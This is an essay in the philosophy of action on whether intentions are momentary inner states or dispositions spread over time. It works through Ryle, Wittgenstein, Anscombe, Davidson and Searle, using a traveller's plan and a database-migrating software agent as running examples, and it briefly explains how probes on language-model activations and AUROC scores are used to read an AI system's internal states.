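# Are Intentions Momentary Inner States or Dispositions Spread Over Time?

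## What it means to intend something at a moment and over time

An intention is a commitment to doing something. A woman who intends to visit her sister in the spring, rather than merely liking the idea, has settled the matter, at least for now, and can begin to arrange other things around it. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about what an intention is. Some hold that it is a state inside the person, fully present at each moment while she has it. Others hold that it consists in how she is disposed to think and act over a longer stretch, so that no single moment contains the whole of it. The answer matters in ethics and criminal law, where people are often judged by what they intended. More recently, it has also come to matter to people who oversee AI systems, who want to know whether inspecting a system's internal workings at one moment can reveal what the system is working toward.

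### Three uses of the word

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opens by dividing the subject into three topics: expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes its examples from the writing of the entry. The writer intends to finish by the end of the month, types with the further intention of producing an opening sentence, and types the words intentionally.

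In ordinary cases, one use can apply without another. A man can intend to write a book review before he has opened the book. Philosophers call this pure intending because he has not yet taken any step toward writing it. A woman can drum her fingers intentionally but for no particular reason, in which case there is no further intention with which she drums them. She can also intentionally wave to a friend without having planned to. And people sometimes count as doing intentionally what they merely foresee. Someone who drags a suitcase downstairs at five in the morning, knowing that the noise will wake the neighbor, arguably wakes him intentionally, although waking him was not part of the plan.

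Despite such cases, Anscombe thought it implausible that the word is simply ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats explaining the unity of the three uses as the main task of a theory of intention. Most philosophers now start with intention as a mental state and explain the other uses in terms of it. A minority start with action and regard an intention for the future as an action in its earliest stage. The puzzle about time is hardest to solve for future-directed intentions, which are intentions to do something later, because a person holds them before taking any step, when there is no visible action in which to locate them.

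### Ana's flight and the database

Ana decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday. On Tuesday she works on a budget all day and never thinks about Boston. That night she sleeps, for some hours without dreaming. On Wednesday a colleague suggests lunch on Friday, and she says no without going over her reasons for the trip. On Thursday she packs. Most people would say that she intended to fly the whole time. If somebody had asked her husband at three on Wednesday morning, while she slept, whether she intended to go to Boston, he would have said yes. It is much less obvious what in her at that hour would have made his answer true.

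The other case involves a software agent, a program in which a language model operates tools. An engineer tells the agent to move a company's customer database to a new server, which takes it 200 steps. At step 5 it lists the tables, by step 60 it is copying them, at step 117 it is handling an error about a date format, and at step 200 it reports that the new server is running. Philosophers dispute whether such a system intends anything. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe positions on whether language models have beliefs and desires, ranging from denial to full acceptance. Whichever position is right, we can still ask whether the thing that keeps the 200 steps directed at one result is a momentary state or a disposition spread over time. At step 117, nearly everything the agent computes may concern dates, even though the step is part of moving the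 database.

### States, processes and dispositions

Much of the dispute depends on the different ways things occupy time. An event happens and is then over, like Ana's decision on Monday. A process goes on in phases, as when Ana packs by folding her shirts and then closing the case. A state, such as her knowing her hotel's address on Tuesday, holds without such phases. In *Occurrent States*, Steward (2018) distinguishes processes from states with a grammatical test that builds on work by the philosopher Zeno Vendler: we can answer "What is Ana doing?" by naming a process ("She is packing") but not a state ("She is knowing the address").

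Processes and states also differ in what we can infer about the parts of a period. If Ana was packing from eight until nine, she was packing during every part of that hour. But if she packed a suitcase in an hour, she did not pack it in any part of the hour. If she knew the address all week, she knew it at every instant of the week. Steward allows that a process can have gaps. A cook who breaks off to answer the phone can truthfully tell the caller that he is making a cake, if he keeps his purpose. So here a continuing intention, or something close to one, makes the break a pause rather than the end of the baking.

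A disposition is a tendency to behave, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Ana's intention, whatever else it may be, comes with dispositions to turn down a Friday lunch, to look for her passport if it is not in the drawer, and to be annoyed if the airline cancels.

Philosophers also sort mental states into occurrent and standing ones. An occurrent state is active at a given time, such as Ana's current judgment that her suitcase is too heavy. A standing state is one a person has while it is inactive, such as an intention Ana keeps through the night. Philosophers of mind often use this distinction, usually without explaining it much. In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2018) found two common accounts of it. One equates occurrent states with conscious states, and the other equates non-occurrent states with dispositions, which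 makes occurrent states the manifestations of dispositions. Bartlett argued that neither account is adequate and proposed that occurrent states are active states.

Ana's week gives some reason to agree. On Thursday evening she packs her warmest coat while following a radio play. Her intention to go to Boston is guiding her hands, but she is conscious only of the play, so an account that ties occurrence to consciousness would group her intention with those of a sleeper. The dispositional account has a different problem, because a state can be a disposition and be active at the same time. A glass is still fragile at the instant it shatters, and Ana is still disposed to get to Boston while she hurries to the gate. "Dispositional" is therefore a poor name for the states that are inactive. The description is easier if activity is the criterion, because Ana then has one intention that is active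 while she packs and inactive while she sleeps.

It remains unclear what activity is. Bartlett's companion paper, *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), treats occurrent states as processes, things that go on. He thought this made trouble for functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. He argued that a functional state, as usually conceived, cannot be a process, so functionalists would have to stop picking out states by purely abstract causal roles. Steward holds that whatever unfolds is not a state, which makes "occurrent state" close to a contradiction. She would speak instead of the state of being engaged in a process, such as reading. Similarly, a liquid's temperature of 85 degrees is a state even though the liquid's molecules are moving.

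Some of this disagreement is about words. In Ana's case, it is enough to call a state active when it is influencing what she is thinking or doing. Both sides can agree that something happens in her while she packs that does not happen while she sleeps, and that she has the intention at both times.

### Three questions that arguments run together

One can ask what an intention is, how much time must pass for one to exist, and what an observer must look at to find one. Writers on intention often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered the others.

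The main accounts treat an intention as an inner state with a certain functional role, a pattern of dispositions, or an action already under way. The best-known inner-state view is Michael Bratman's, on which intentions commit people to plans. Anscombe resisted the picture behind the inner-state view even for actions in progress. She argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning some extra feature that it has at the time.

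Even if an intention is an inner state, it may need to last for some time in order to exist at all. Steward calls this idea temporal holism. A state is holistic in her sense if whether it holds at an instant normally depends on whether it holds over a period that includes the instant, and not the other way around. Love is her clearest example. Someone who loved her husband for ten years loved him at every instant of those years, but nobody could love a person for only an instant. Steward was answering Matthew Soteriou, who had limited this sort of dependence to states bound up with consciousness. He had supposed that a belief lasts through dreamless sleep because the sleeper has it at each successive instant. Steward thinks that even belief and knowledge at an instant may depend on the longer period. She asks what would make it true that a person knew for a single instant that Beijing is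 the capital of China, since knowledge has to connect with someone's abilities and history.

If intention is like love in this respect, then at three on Wednesday morning Ana does intend to fly to Boston, but only because of how things stand with her over a longer time. If an exact physical copy of the sleeping Ana existed for only a thousandth of a second, would it intend to fly to Boston? Someone who thinks that a momentary inner condition is sufficient for intending must say that it would, while a holist will say that it would not. Neither answer is absurd, and no scan could decide between them, since the two brains would give the same scan.

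Whether intentions are inner states or dispositions spread over a week does not settle how long an observer must watch to detect one. Suppose that Ana's intention is an inner state, wholly present in her brain at three in the morning. A neuroscientist with a perfect scan from that moment might still be unable to find it, because no pattern among the billions in the scan is labelled as the plan to go to Boston. To learn which pattern matters, he might have to scan her on many nights and compare the results with what she went on to do. Suppose instead that her intending is just her dispositions across the week. An observer might still need only a second to read the note on her refrigerator with the flight number and the word "Friday". Similarly, nobody can run for only an instant, but one photograph of a sprinter in mid-stride is usually good evidence that she was running.

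How to interpret a search for an intention that finds nothing depends on what an intention is. If the goal of moving the database has to be present in the agent's internal state at every step, and a sound method finds no trace of it at step 117, then the agent has dropped the goal. If the goal can instead consist in how the agent would continue from step 117, given its instructions and notes, then the agent may still be pursuing it even though the method found nothing.

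### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Millière and Buckner give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to make the next prediction. The text available at a step is the context. An agent's context includes the engineer's instructions, the model's earlier output, its notes and the results its tools have returned. Inside the network, each token begins as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list using information from other tokens, so that "it" in a sentence about a class can carry information about the class. These temporary numbers are the activations. Training fixes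 the weights, which are the numbers that control these revisions and determine how the network responds to any input. While the agent moves the database, the context grows but the weights stay the same from step 1 to step 200. A snapshot is a reading of the internal state at one moment or one token, and a run is the whole sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results.

To read a snapshot, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations. For example, they might record a model's activations on sentences with singular and plural subjects, train the probe to tell the two apart, and test it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased the information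 about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. A common score for probes and other detectors is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe meant to flag steps at which an agent is about to delete data has an AUROC of 90%, it will score a random step of that kind above a random harmless step 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC does not determine what score should trigger an alarm, and where deletions are rare, most alarms can be false even when the AUROC is high.

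## Ryle, Wittgenstein and Anscombe: intention is not an inner episode (1949–1963)

Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe all denied that intending is something that goes on inside a person alongside her actions, but their approaches differed. Ryle replaced the inner event with dispositions, Wittgenstein distrusted the search for any such thing, and Anscombe started from the questions people ask one another about their actions.

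### Ryle's case against acts of will

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked an old theory of voluntary action. According to the theory, a person must not only think of an outcome and want it, but also perform a further mental act, a volition, to set the muscles going. A man pulls a trigger intentionally only if a volition makes his finger move. Ryle saw this theory as part of a wider myth, "the ghost in the machine", in which a series of hidden mental events causes a person's visible behaviour.

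Ryle pointed out that only theorists mention volitions. Novelists describe their characters' gestures, daydreams and qualms, but never their acts of will, and people don't report having performed any. We also don't know how to count or time them. We can't say how many someone performs in reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards, or whether a boy performs his volition to take the high dive as he sets foot on the ladder, when he counts to three and does not go, or just before he springs. Defenders of the theory hold that volitions are conscious, so they ought to find such questions easy.

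This shows less than Ryle wanted. Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, remarks that we can ask awkward questions about whether chickens or eggs came first without concluding that either is mythical. Still, the difficulty counts against anyone who claims to know of volitions by noticing them.

Ryle also argued that, if the theory were true, judges and parents could only guess at another person's volitions. They never witness these volitions, so they would have to infer them from the actions they wanted them to explain. Even the man who pulled the trigger could not be sure that his volition caused the pull and did not merely come before it. Ryle also questioned how something outside the physical world could move a muscle. That last difficulty disappears if volitions are events in the brain, but Ryle's most famous objection does not depend on what volitions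 are made of.

The theory of volitions holds that an act is voluntary because a volition caused it. But people also think, imagine and concentrate voluntarily, so the theory must apply to mental acts as well as bodily ones. If a man cannot help having the volition to pull a trigger, it is absurd to call the pull voluntary. If the volition is itself voluntary, an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on without end. A defender could say that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle replied that they would then presumably not be virtuous or wicked either, which is awkward for moralists who rest praise and blame on them. Wittgenstein took a similar view in section 613 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), writing that it makes no sense to speak of willing to will, because "willing" is not the name of an action.

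The regress is a good argument against the view that every voluntary act must be caused by an act of will, but it does not apply to Ana's intention to fly to Boston. Ryle distinguished volitions from choosing and resolving, which he accepted as familiar processes. A man can resolve to go to the dentist and then backslide, whereas a volition was supposed to produce movement. Ana made up her mind on Monday, but the intention she had from then on was not an act. Since the regress arises only for acts that have to be voluntary, someone who thinks of intention as a lasting inner state can accept everything Ryle said about volitions.

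### Dispositions that show in many ways

Ryle proposed that many mental words describe what a person can do or is prone to do, rather than hidden events. The simplest dispositions, such as a smoker's habit, show in nearly the same way every time, and Ryle called these single-track. Most of the dispositions that interest us in people show in many different ways. To convey Elizabeth Bennet's pride, Jane Austen had to show her acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in a great many situations. Belief also shows in many ways. A skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight, but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, has his doubts.

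Ryle's examples are mostly of knowledge, belief, motive and skill, but the idea extends easily to an intention like Ana's. Intending to fly on Friday would then be a many-track disposition, which shows when she turns down lunch, when she packs, and when she feels a jolt of alarm at news of an airport strike. None of these is the intention, and no separate inner act of intending has to accompany them.

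Ryle wrote that to have a disposition is "not to be in a particular state". He called a statement that someone has a disposition an "inference-ticket", which entitles us to infer some facts from others. If we know that John Doe knows French and that he has read a French telegram, we may infer that he understood it. Ryle thought it a mistake to look for a further fact behind such a statement.

On this account, we can learn little from a single performance on its own. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we find out whether he was skilful or lucky by looking at his other shots, whether he steadied his breathing, and what advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. But Ryle thought that some of what matters is present during the performance itself. A careful driver is ready for a runaway donkey to cross his path even though he has not foreseen it, and his readiness already shows in how he handles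 the car on an empty road. Words such as "careful" describe partly what someone is doing now and partly what he would do in other circumstances.

### One second and its surroundings

In section 583 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether anyone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, no matter what came before or after it. He is answering an imagined critic who complains that Wittgenstein talks as though the critic were not really hoping now. Wittgenstein replies that what is happening now does matter, but that its surroundings give it its importance. In section 584 he imagines cutting one minute out of a coronation and placing it among people for whom gold is the cheapest of metals. The crown is placed on the king's head just as before, but among these people it is a parody of a respectable hat.

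Those remarks concern hope and love, and the surroundings in them include customs, language and money as well as earlier and later times. Wittgenstein turned to intention in sections 635 to 646. If I was about to say something and did not, I can recall details such as an opened mouth or a half-formed thought, but even together they do not show what I intended. He compares them to a snapshot that shows only a hand, a bit of a face and a hat, with the rest dark, although I seem to know for certain what the whole picture represented. He allowed that a person can intend to deceive someone "for a moment", but doubted that in reporting this she describes only a momentary process, since certain things had to come before it for her to have had that intention. Even if she found that a particular tickle accompanied every one of her intentions, she would have no right to call the tickle the intention.

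These remarks make a strong case that no feeling or image is an intention by itself, but they leave open whether an intention can be wholly present at a single moment. A banknote is a banknote only because a central bank issued it, and examining the paper alone could not distinguish it from a perfect forgery. Yet the whole note is in my wallet at noon. In the same way, Ana could be in a state on Tuesday that counts as an intention to fly to Boston only because she decided to on Monday and airlines exist. Wittgenstein would probably have disliked this suggestion, but his examples do not rule it out.

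Wittgenstein made a more specific claim about time in *Zettel* (1967), a collection of notes published after his death. In section 45 he wrote that an intention is not an emotion, a mood, a sensation or an image, that it is not a state of consciousness, and that it lacks "genuine duration". In the next remark he takes a case very like Ana's, in which someone says that he intends to leave tomorrow, and asks whether he intends it the whole time or intermittently. He answers in section 47 that to intend something intermittently would be to have the intention, drop it, take it up again, and so on. People do sometimes waver like that, but someone who thinks about his journey only now and then is not wavering.

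A toothache, by comparison, starts, throbs, lets up for ten minutes and returns, and the sufferer could time it. Mole quotes a later remark from *Zettel* in which Wittgenstein said that all sensations have genuine duration and that one can give their beginning and end. Having a beginning and end cannot be the whole difference between sensations and intentions, because we can also date intentions. Ana had hers from Monday to Friday. Mole observes that we can date knowledge too, although Wittgenstein said nobody could time it with a stopwatch. A woman may know a telephone number from when she looks it up until other numbers make her forget it.

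Mole describes several reasons why it might be impossible to time a mental phenomenon with a stopwatch. For example, the phenomenon may depend on something that has not happened yet. Nobody can start a watch at the winning goal of a football match, because nobody knows which goal that is until the match is over. Or its nature may lie in its whole course, as he thinks Wittgenstein believed of love. Neither reason fits Ana's intention very well. She knows on Monday evening that she intends to go, and if she changed her mind on Thursday, it would still be true that on Tuesday she had intended to go. So an intention seems to depend less on what follows it than love does. Section 50 of *Zettel* offers a better clue. Wittgenstein noted there that one can disturb a person's thinking, and asked whether one can disturb her intending. A ringing telephone can interrupt Ana's planning but not her intention,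 because the intention was not occupying her.

### Anscombe's "Why?"

McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, argues that Wittgenstein had been working out most of the basic elements of Anscombe's account. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense, a positive answer gives a reason for acting and not just a cause. If a neighbour asks Ana why she is scratching the floor with her suitcase and Ana did not know she was doing it, the question does not apply. Anscombe held that it also does not apply if Ana knows what she is doing only by observing it. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question and reports that there is nothing to add.

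Repeatedly asking "Why?" reveals an order in what a person is doing. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He pumps to supply a house with water, and he supplies the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people inside and bring down a government. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, likens these to nested dolls, each a wider description of the action inside it. The man also hopes that a better world will follow, but that is not part of what he is doing, because he does not understand how the deaths would lead to it. The intention is in this order, and one finds it by asking what he is doing and why, not by looking for something else that happens alongside the pumping.

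Anscombe also argued against the view that an intention is an extra item which makes mere movements intentional. If it were, it seems that one could attach any intention to any movements, and the man at the pump could escape a charge of murder by deciding that he was only earning his wages. Millgram rightly finds this argument unconvincing as it stands. Someone who thinks that intentions are mental states will say that they guide behaviour, and a state that guided a man's arm to poison a household could not be just any intention he chose to announce.

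The question "Why?" also connects present actions with future ones. If someone asks Ana on Thursday why she is packing, she can say "I'm flying to Boston" or "I'm going to fly to Boston", and either answer explains the packing in the same way. Anscombe therefore saw no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to "Why are you doing B?" She also didn't think that intention for the future needed a separate theory once we understand intentional action and acting with a further intention. Michael Thompson later developed this into a full account of intention, on which to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Anscombe's observation works best when the person is already doing something that the intention explains, unlike Ana on Tuesday, when she is working on a budget that has nothing to do with Boston.

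Anscombe disagreed sharply with Ryle about how people know their own minds, and Millgram notes that she complained about his dispositional analyses. Ryle thought that people discover their own motives in the same kind of way as they discover other people's. But Ana does not learn that she is going to Boston by noticing that she tends to refuse Friday lunches. In section 631 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man says that he is going to take two powders and that in half an hour he will be sick. He predicts the sickness from how powders affect people, but he does not base his statement that he will take them on observations of his own behaviour. If intentions are dispositions, they are unusual ones, because people can normally say what they intend without checking how they behave.

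### Other beliefs and desires

What Ana is disposed to do depends on her beliefs and other desires as well as her intention to fly. She will look for her passport in the drawer only if she thinks it may be there. She will refuse Friday lunch unless she wants to hide the trip from her colleague, in which case she may accept and cancel later. If she believes that the airline has cancelled the flight, she may spend Friday morning on the sofa. For any behaviour we choose as the mark of her intention, we can imagine beliefs and desires that would prevent it, and others that would produce it without the intention. For example, a woman who only wanted to make her husband think she was leaving would pack the same suitcase.

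Adding the missing conditions makes the analysis circular. Suppose we say that Ana will look in the drawer if she wants to find her passport and believes that it is probably there. "Wants" and "believes" are the kind of words that the analysis was supposed to explain, and if we explain them by dispositions in turn, we will need to mention her other attitudes, including her intentions. Philosophers call this the holism of the mental. Because of it, no list of statements about Ana's movements can translate "Ana intends to fly".

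The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports that readers have generally taken Ryle to argue for philosophical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about the mind are really about behaviour and tendencies to behave. Some of his pages support a milder reading, on which he never claimed that a mental state could be spelled out in a complete list of if-then statements, or that such a list had to avoid mental words. He said that spelling out even an animal's gregariousness would take an infinite series of if-then statements, and he counted inferring and imagining among the ways in which a belief shows.

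A defender can therefore give up the translation and still hold that intentions are dispositions. What a bishop threatens in chess depends on where all the other pieces stand, but there is still a definite rule for how it moves. Similarly, an intention might make a regular contribution to what someone does, although we see it only in combination with her other attitudes. I think this answer succeeds, but it explains only how intentions fit together with beliefs and desires, and no longer what any of them is in other terms. It also means that someone watching Ana cannot test for one intention without assuming a good deal about the rest of her mind.

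### Does a disposition explain anything?

Ana packed because she intended to go to Boston. If intending to go is just being disposed to do things like pack, this seems to mean that she packed because she tends to do such things. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Ryle accepted that a disposition does not explain why something happens at one moment rather than another. When a man politely passes his neighbour the salt, the cause is hearing the neighbour ask for it. Explaining the act by his politeness places it among other courtesies we can expect of him. The explanation of Ana's packing is informative in the same way. It rules out the possibility that she is sending her coats to a charity shop, and it lets us predict that she will set an alarm for Friday.

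Yet it does not explain why Ana packed when others in her office who also had a suitcase and a free Thursday evening did not. We expect that something about her present state made the difference. A glass breaks when a stone hits it partly because of how its atoms are bonded, and this bonding is the causal basis of its brittleness. Ana's dispositions presumably have a basis too, most of it in her brain. If so, "because she intended to go" can refer to a real cause even when the speaker knows nothing about neurons, just as people explained breakages by brittleness long before they knew about atoms.

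Ryle would have disagreed. He made fun of people who think a wire cannot be a conductor unless something is now going on in it behind the scenes, and he observed that we often know a wire conducts without having found any such thing. He was right about that, but his example works against him, because physicists did find out what makes copper conduct. A disposition may have a basis even when we don't know what it is. The basis also need not be a process, or a single item in a single place. If Ana would miss her plane without the note on her refrigerator, the note is part of what keeps her disposed to reach the gate on time.

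### Three o'clock on Wednesday morning

Ryle himself used the example of a sleeping man who knows French. Saying that he knows French means, roughly, that he would respond suitably if someone spoke to him in French or handed him a French newspaper. We do not take it back because he fails to respond while he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. Similarly, Ana's husband can say that she intends to fly to Boston without implying that anything to do with Boston is going on in her. Ryle allowed for short-term inference-tickets, and this one is valid from Monday until she flies or changes her mind. On this view, Wittgenstein's question about intending intermittently also has an easy answer. Ana did not drop her intention when she fell asleep, so she will not have to take it up again at breakfast.

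Ana's intention cannot consist only in what she would do if somebody woke her. Suppose Clara has never considered going to Boston but is so impulsive that if anyone woke her and suggested it, she would say at once that she was flying on Friday. Clara is disposed to form an intention, whereas Ana already has one. Both would give the same answer when woken, but only Ana would have turned down a Friday lunch on Tuesday, before anyone had mentioned Boston, and only her answer would stem from a decision she had already made. Something must therefore preserve Monday's decision while she sleeps. It may be entirely inactive, like the bonds in an unbroken glass, but without it we could not explain what she says when she wakes. In *No Intentions in the Brain* (2019), Kalis develops a Wittgensteinian alternative, on which talk of intentions refers to patterns that extend over space and time.

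A disposition can take days to show itself, but a thing can have it at a single instant. A glass that lasted for only an instant would still be brittle. One can therefore agree with Ryle that nothing need be going on in Ana while she sleeps, and still hold that her intention is wholly present at three in the morning. If her dispositions depend only on how she is at that moment, her momentary copy would have them too, so a purely dispositional account implies that the copy intends to fly to Boston. Wittgenstein's remarks about surroundings suggest that it does not, since the copy never made a decision on Monday.

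## Davidson and the return of intention as a state of mind (1963–1983)

Around 1960, most philosophers who had learned from Wittgenstein thought that a person's reasons could not cause her actions. Donald Davidson came to doubt this while supervising a dissertation on action by Dan Bennett, who, according to Lepore and Ludwig, had spent a year in England with Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire before writing it. Bennett's work persuaded Davidson that explanations by reasons can also be causal explanations, and he argued for this at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1963. In a paper published in 1978, he also gave up the view, shared by his opponents, that an intention is not a state. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) includes both papers.

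### Having a reason and acting on it

For Davidson, a person's reason for doing something consists of a belief and a "pro attitude", his broad term for wanting, valuing, feeling obliged and so on. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also warns a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson thought the man does only one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His belief and desire explain why he flipped the switch, but not why he warned the prowler.

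Anscombe could have accepted all of this. But Davidson also claimed that the belief and desire cause the action. His main argument was that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks that exercise would help, and plays tennis twice a week. He may be playing to lose weight, or only because he likes his partner's company. He has the same belief and desire either way. Davidson explained the difference by saying that the belief and desire cause him to play in the first case but not in the second.

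Davidson's opponents thought that reasons explain an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In an example from A. I. Melden, we understand why a driver raises his arm when we learn that he is signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that the new description helps, but said it assumes what needs explaining. The driver might be approaching a turn and know that he ought to signal and how, but raise his arm to wave to a friend.

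Davidson offered this as the best available account, not as a proof. A follower of Anscombe could look for the difference elsewhere, for example in what each man would do if things changed. The man who plays tennis to lose weight would probably stop if he learned it wasn't working, while the man who plays because he likes the company would carry on. But that difference would need a basis in the two men, just as a glass's brittleness needs a basis in the glass, and Davidson's account of that basis is at least a natural one.

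Davidson also replied to the usual objections, including the objection that beliefs and desires can't be causes because they are states, and causes have to be events. He pointed out that a bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, which is a state. There is often a suitable event as well, such as when a driver notices his turn coming up and then signals. Davidson thought philosophers had missed such events because they were looking for something like a twinge or an act of will.

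Another objection was that causation requires laws, and nobody knows a law that connects wanting to lose weight with playing tennis. But we can see a rock break a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Davidson held that some law must cover each case of causation, though it may describe the events in different terms than we do. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, we wouldn't expect the law to mention page numbers. Similarly, the laws that cover our actions might be neurological and not include words like "want".

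### "No thing at all"

In 1963 Davidson did not treat intentions as the causes of intentional actions. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, the phrase "the intention" is what Davidson called "syncategorematic", which means that it adds to the meaning of a sentence without standing for anything, like "sake" in "for the sake of peace". It helps to describe James's going to church more fully by adding information about his reasons. James has a belief and a pro attitude, and he acts, but there is no further item that is his intention. Davidson similarly wrote that the driver's intention in raising his arm was "no thing at all".

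The view was attractive because it required only beliefs, pro attitudes and actions, not the acts of will that Ryle had ridiculed. Davidson assumed that once he had explained acting with an intention, he could easily explain intending to do something later. He admitted in the introduction to his collected essays that he had been wrong. When he worked on future-directed intention, he found it the hardest of Anscombe's three topics and came to think that the other two depended on it.

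### The squirrel house

Davidson's example of pure intending was a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never buys a board, and who may not even have deliberated about it or made a decision. Davidson's earlier account could not explain this case, because it described an action in terms of the agent's reasons, and here there is no action. The man's belief and desire are not enough for an intention either, since plenty of people would like a squirrel house and know how to build one but don't intend to.

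Davidson concluded that the intention must be a state, disposition or attitude of some sort. He also thought it incredible that this state should play no part once the man starts work. Suppose someone is writing the word "action". While she writes the "a", the rest of the word is still in the future, and her attitude towards writing it seems the same as it was just before she picked up the pen. Almost every intentional action takes time, so almost every one involves intending to do something not yet done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later work follows Davidson in accepting a state of intending that we cannot reduce to action.

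The philosopher George Wilson denied that there is any pure intending. He held that someone who intends to do something later is always already doing something towards it, even if she is only biding her time or keeping track of opportunities. This is plausible for the man with the squirrel house, who might glance at the price of timber as he passes a shop, but much less so for Ana at three in the morning, when she isn't keeping track of anything.

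### What kind of state?

Davidson denied that an intention is a promise to oneself, because someone who breaks a promise may owe an apology, while someone who changes her mind about a trip usually owes herself nothing. He also denied that it is a belief that one will do the thing. A man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten are coming out, but if they are, he is making ten copies intentionally. Similarly, a sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to intend to shorten sail, but the squall is not in itself evidence that he will. Finally, Davidson argued that intending is not just wanting. He wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wanted more.

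Davidson concluded that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable. Wanting to eat something sweet corresponds to a more limited judgement, that eating it is desirable in so far as it is sweet. Since a candy can be both sweet and poisonous, a person can make one limited judgement in favour of eating it and another against. An all-out judgement is that the action is desirable, with no "in so far as".

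On Monday, Ana cannot judge a particular flight, because she has not taken it yet. Her judgement is about any action of flying to Boston on Friday that fits what she believes about the future. She assumes, for instance, that the airport will be open, but this assumption is not part of what she intends. Davidson intended to eat a hearty breakfast the next day, although he knew that he wouldn't if he wasn't hungry. Saying only that he intended to eat one if he was hungry would have been less accurate, because it would have left out that he expected to be hungry.

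An all-out judgement is hard to explain without mentioning intention. Many people have lain in bed convinced that, all things considered, they should get up. Davidson could say that this is still a judgement relative to their reasons, and that they have not judged all-out in favour of getting up. But then we seem to have little way of recognising an all-out judgement except by what the person intends or does. The philosopher Alfred Mele treats the judgement as a separate state that normally causes the intention. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, objects that a separate intention would be superfluous, since the judgement could control the action directly. But the people who stay in bed give us some reason to think that a judgement about what is best does not always control action.

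Davidson thought of an intention as a judgment, open to revision, about what is desirable given one's present beliefs. He said it need not be anything like a commitment, which Bratman disputes in his planning theory.

### Keeping an intention overnight

Davidson said that he put no weight on the word "judgement", which may suggest something that Ana does at a particular time. He distinguished coming to have an intention, which is an event, from having one, which is a state. The event can be so gradual that nobody can say when it happened. He described pure intending as the state of someone who has formed an intention and has not changed her mind. This description fits Ana while she sleeps. She does not have to judge anything during the night to keep her intention, just as she does not have to think about geography to keep believing that Boston is in Massachusetts.

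Alvin Goldman had already drawn a similar distinction for wants in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He took an occurrent want to be an event or process in consciousness, and a standing want to be a lasting disposition to have occurrent wants. On his view, a standing want influences what someone does by giving rise to occurrent ones. But people do not need a new occurrent want for every movement. In an example of Goldman's that Alston quotes, a desire to take ten steps can cause the whole walk.

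If we define standing intentions in the same way, Ana's intention during the night is a disposition to have an occurrent intention to fly to Boston. This definition is nearly right, but it would also fit the impulsive Clara, so it would need to add that Ana has already settled the matter.

A case of Mele's raises a harder question about how much a person must retain. While sweeping his kitchen, Al notices a corkscrew that belongs in a drawer, and he intends to put it away when he has finished. By the time he has put the broom back in the closet, he knows he meant to do something but has forgotten what. He looks around the room without seeing the corkscrew, and within a minute he remembers and puts it away. Mele asks whether Al had the intention the whole time.

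By Davidson's description he did, since he had formed the intention and never changed his mind. Al also does not seem to decide again when he remembers, which supports this answer. But all that survived may have been a memory of having intended to put the corkscrew away, which led him to form the intention again. Ana's husband could find out what she intends by waking her, but Al is already awake and trying to remember, and for that minute he can't tell anyone what he intends. If his intention did persist, people can have intentions that they are temporarily unable to report, even to themselves.

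### Searle's two kinds of intention

John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) gave an influential account of how a standing intention leads to action. Searle distinguished a prior intention, which a person has before acting, from an intention in action, which she has while acting. When the taxi arrives on Friday, Ana's prior intention to fly to Boston causes an intention in action, which starts her arm moving towards her suitcase and keeps it moving. McDowell (2011) notes that a prior intention may never lead to an action, because the person may be prevented, change her mind or forget.

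Searle's distinction also covers unplanned actions. A woman who waves to a friend on the spur of the moment has an intention in action but no prior intention. Proust (2012), in *Action*, counts this among the innovations of Searle's theory because it shows how unplanned actions can be intentional and share part of the structure of planned ones. Searle also thought that an intention in action is usually more detailed than a prior intention. Someone who plans to vote may intend only to raise her arm, but when she votes, her intention specifies how and how fast her arm rises. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, credits the distinction with solving several problems for causal theories of action, but points out that Searle's followers must still explain what each kind of intention represents and how the two are connected. She later proposed a model with three levels.

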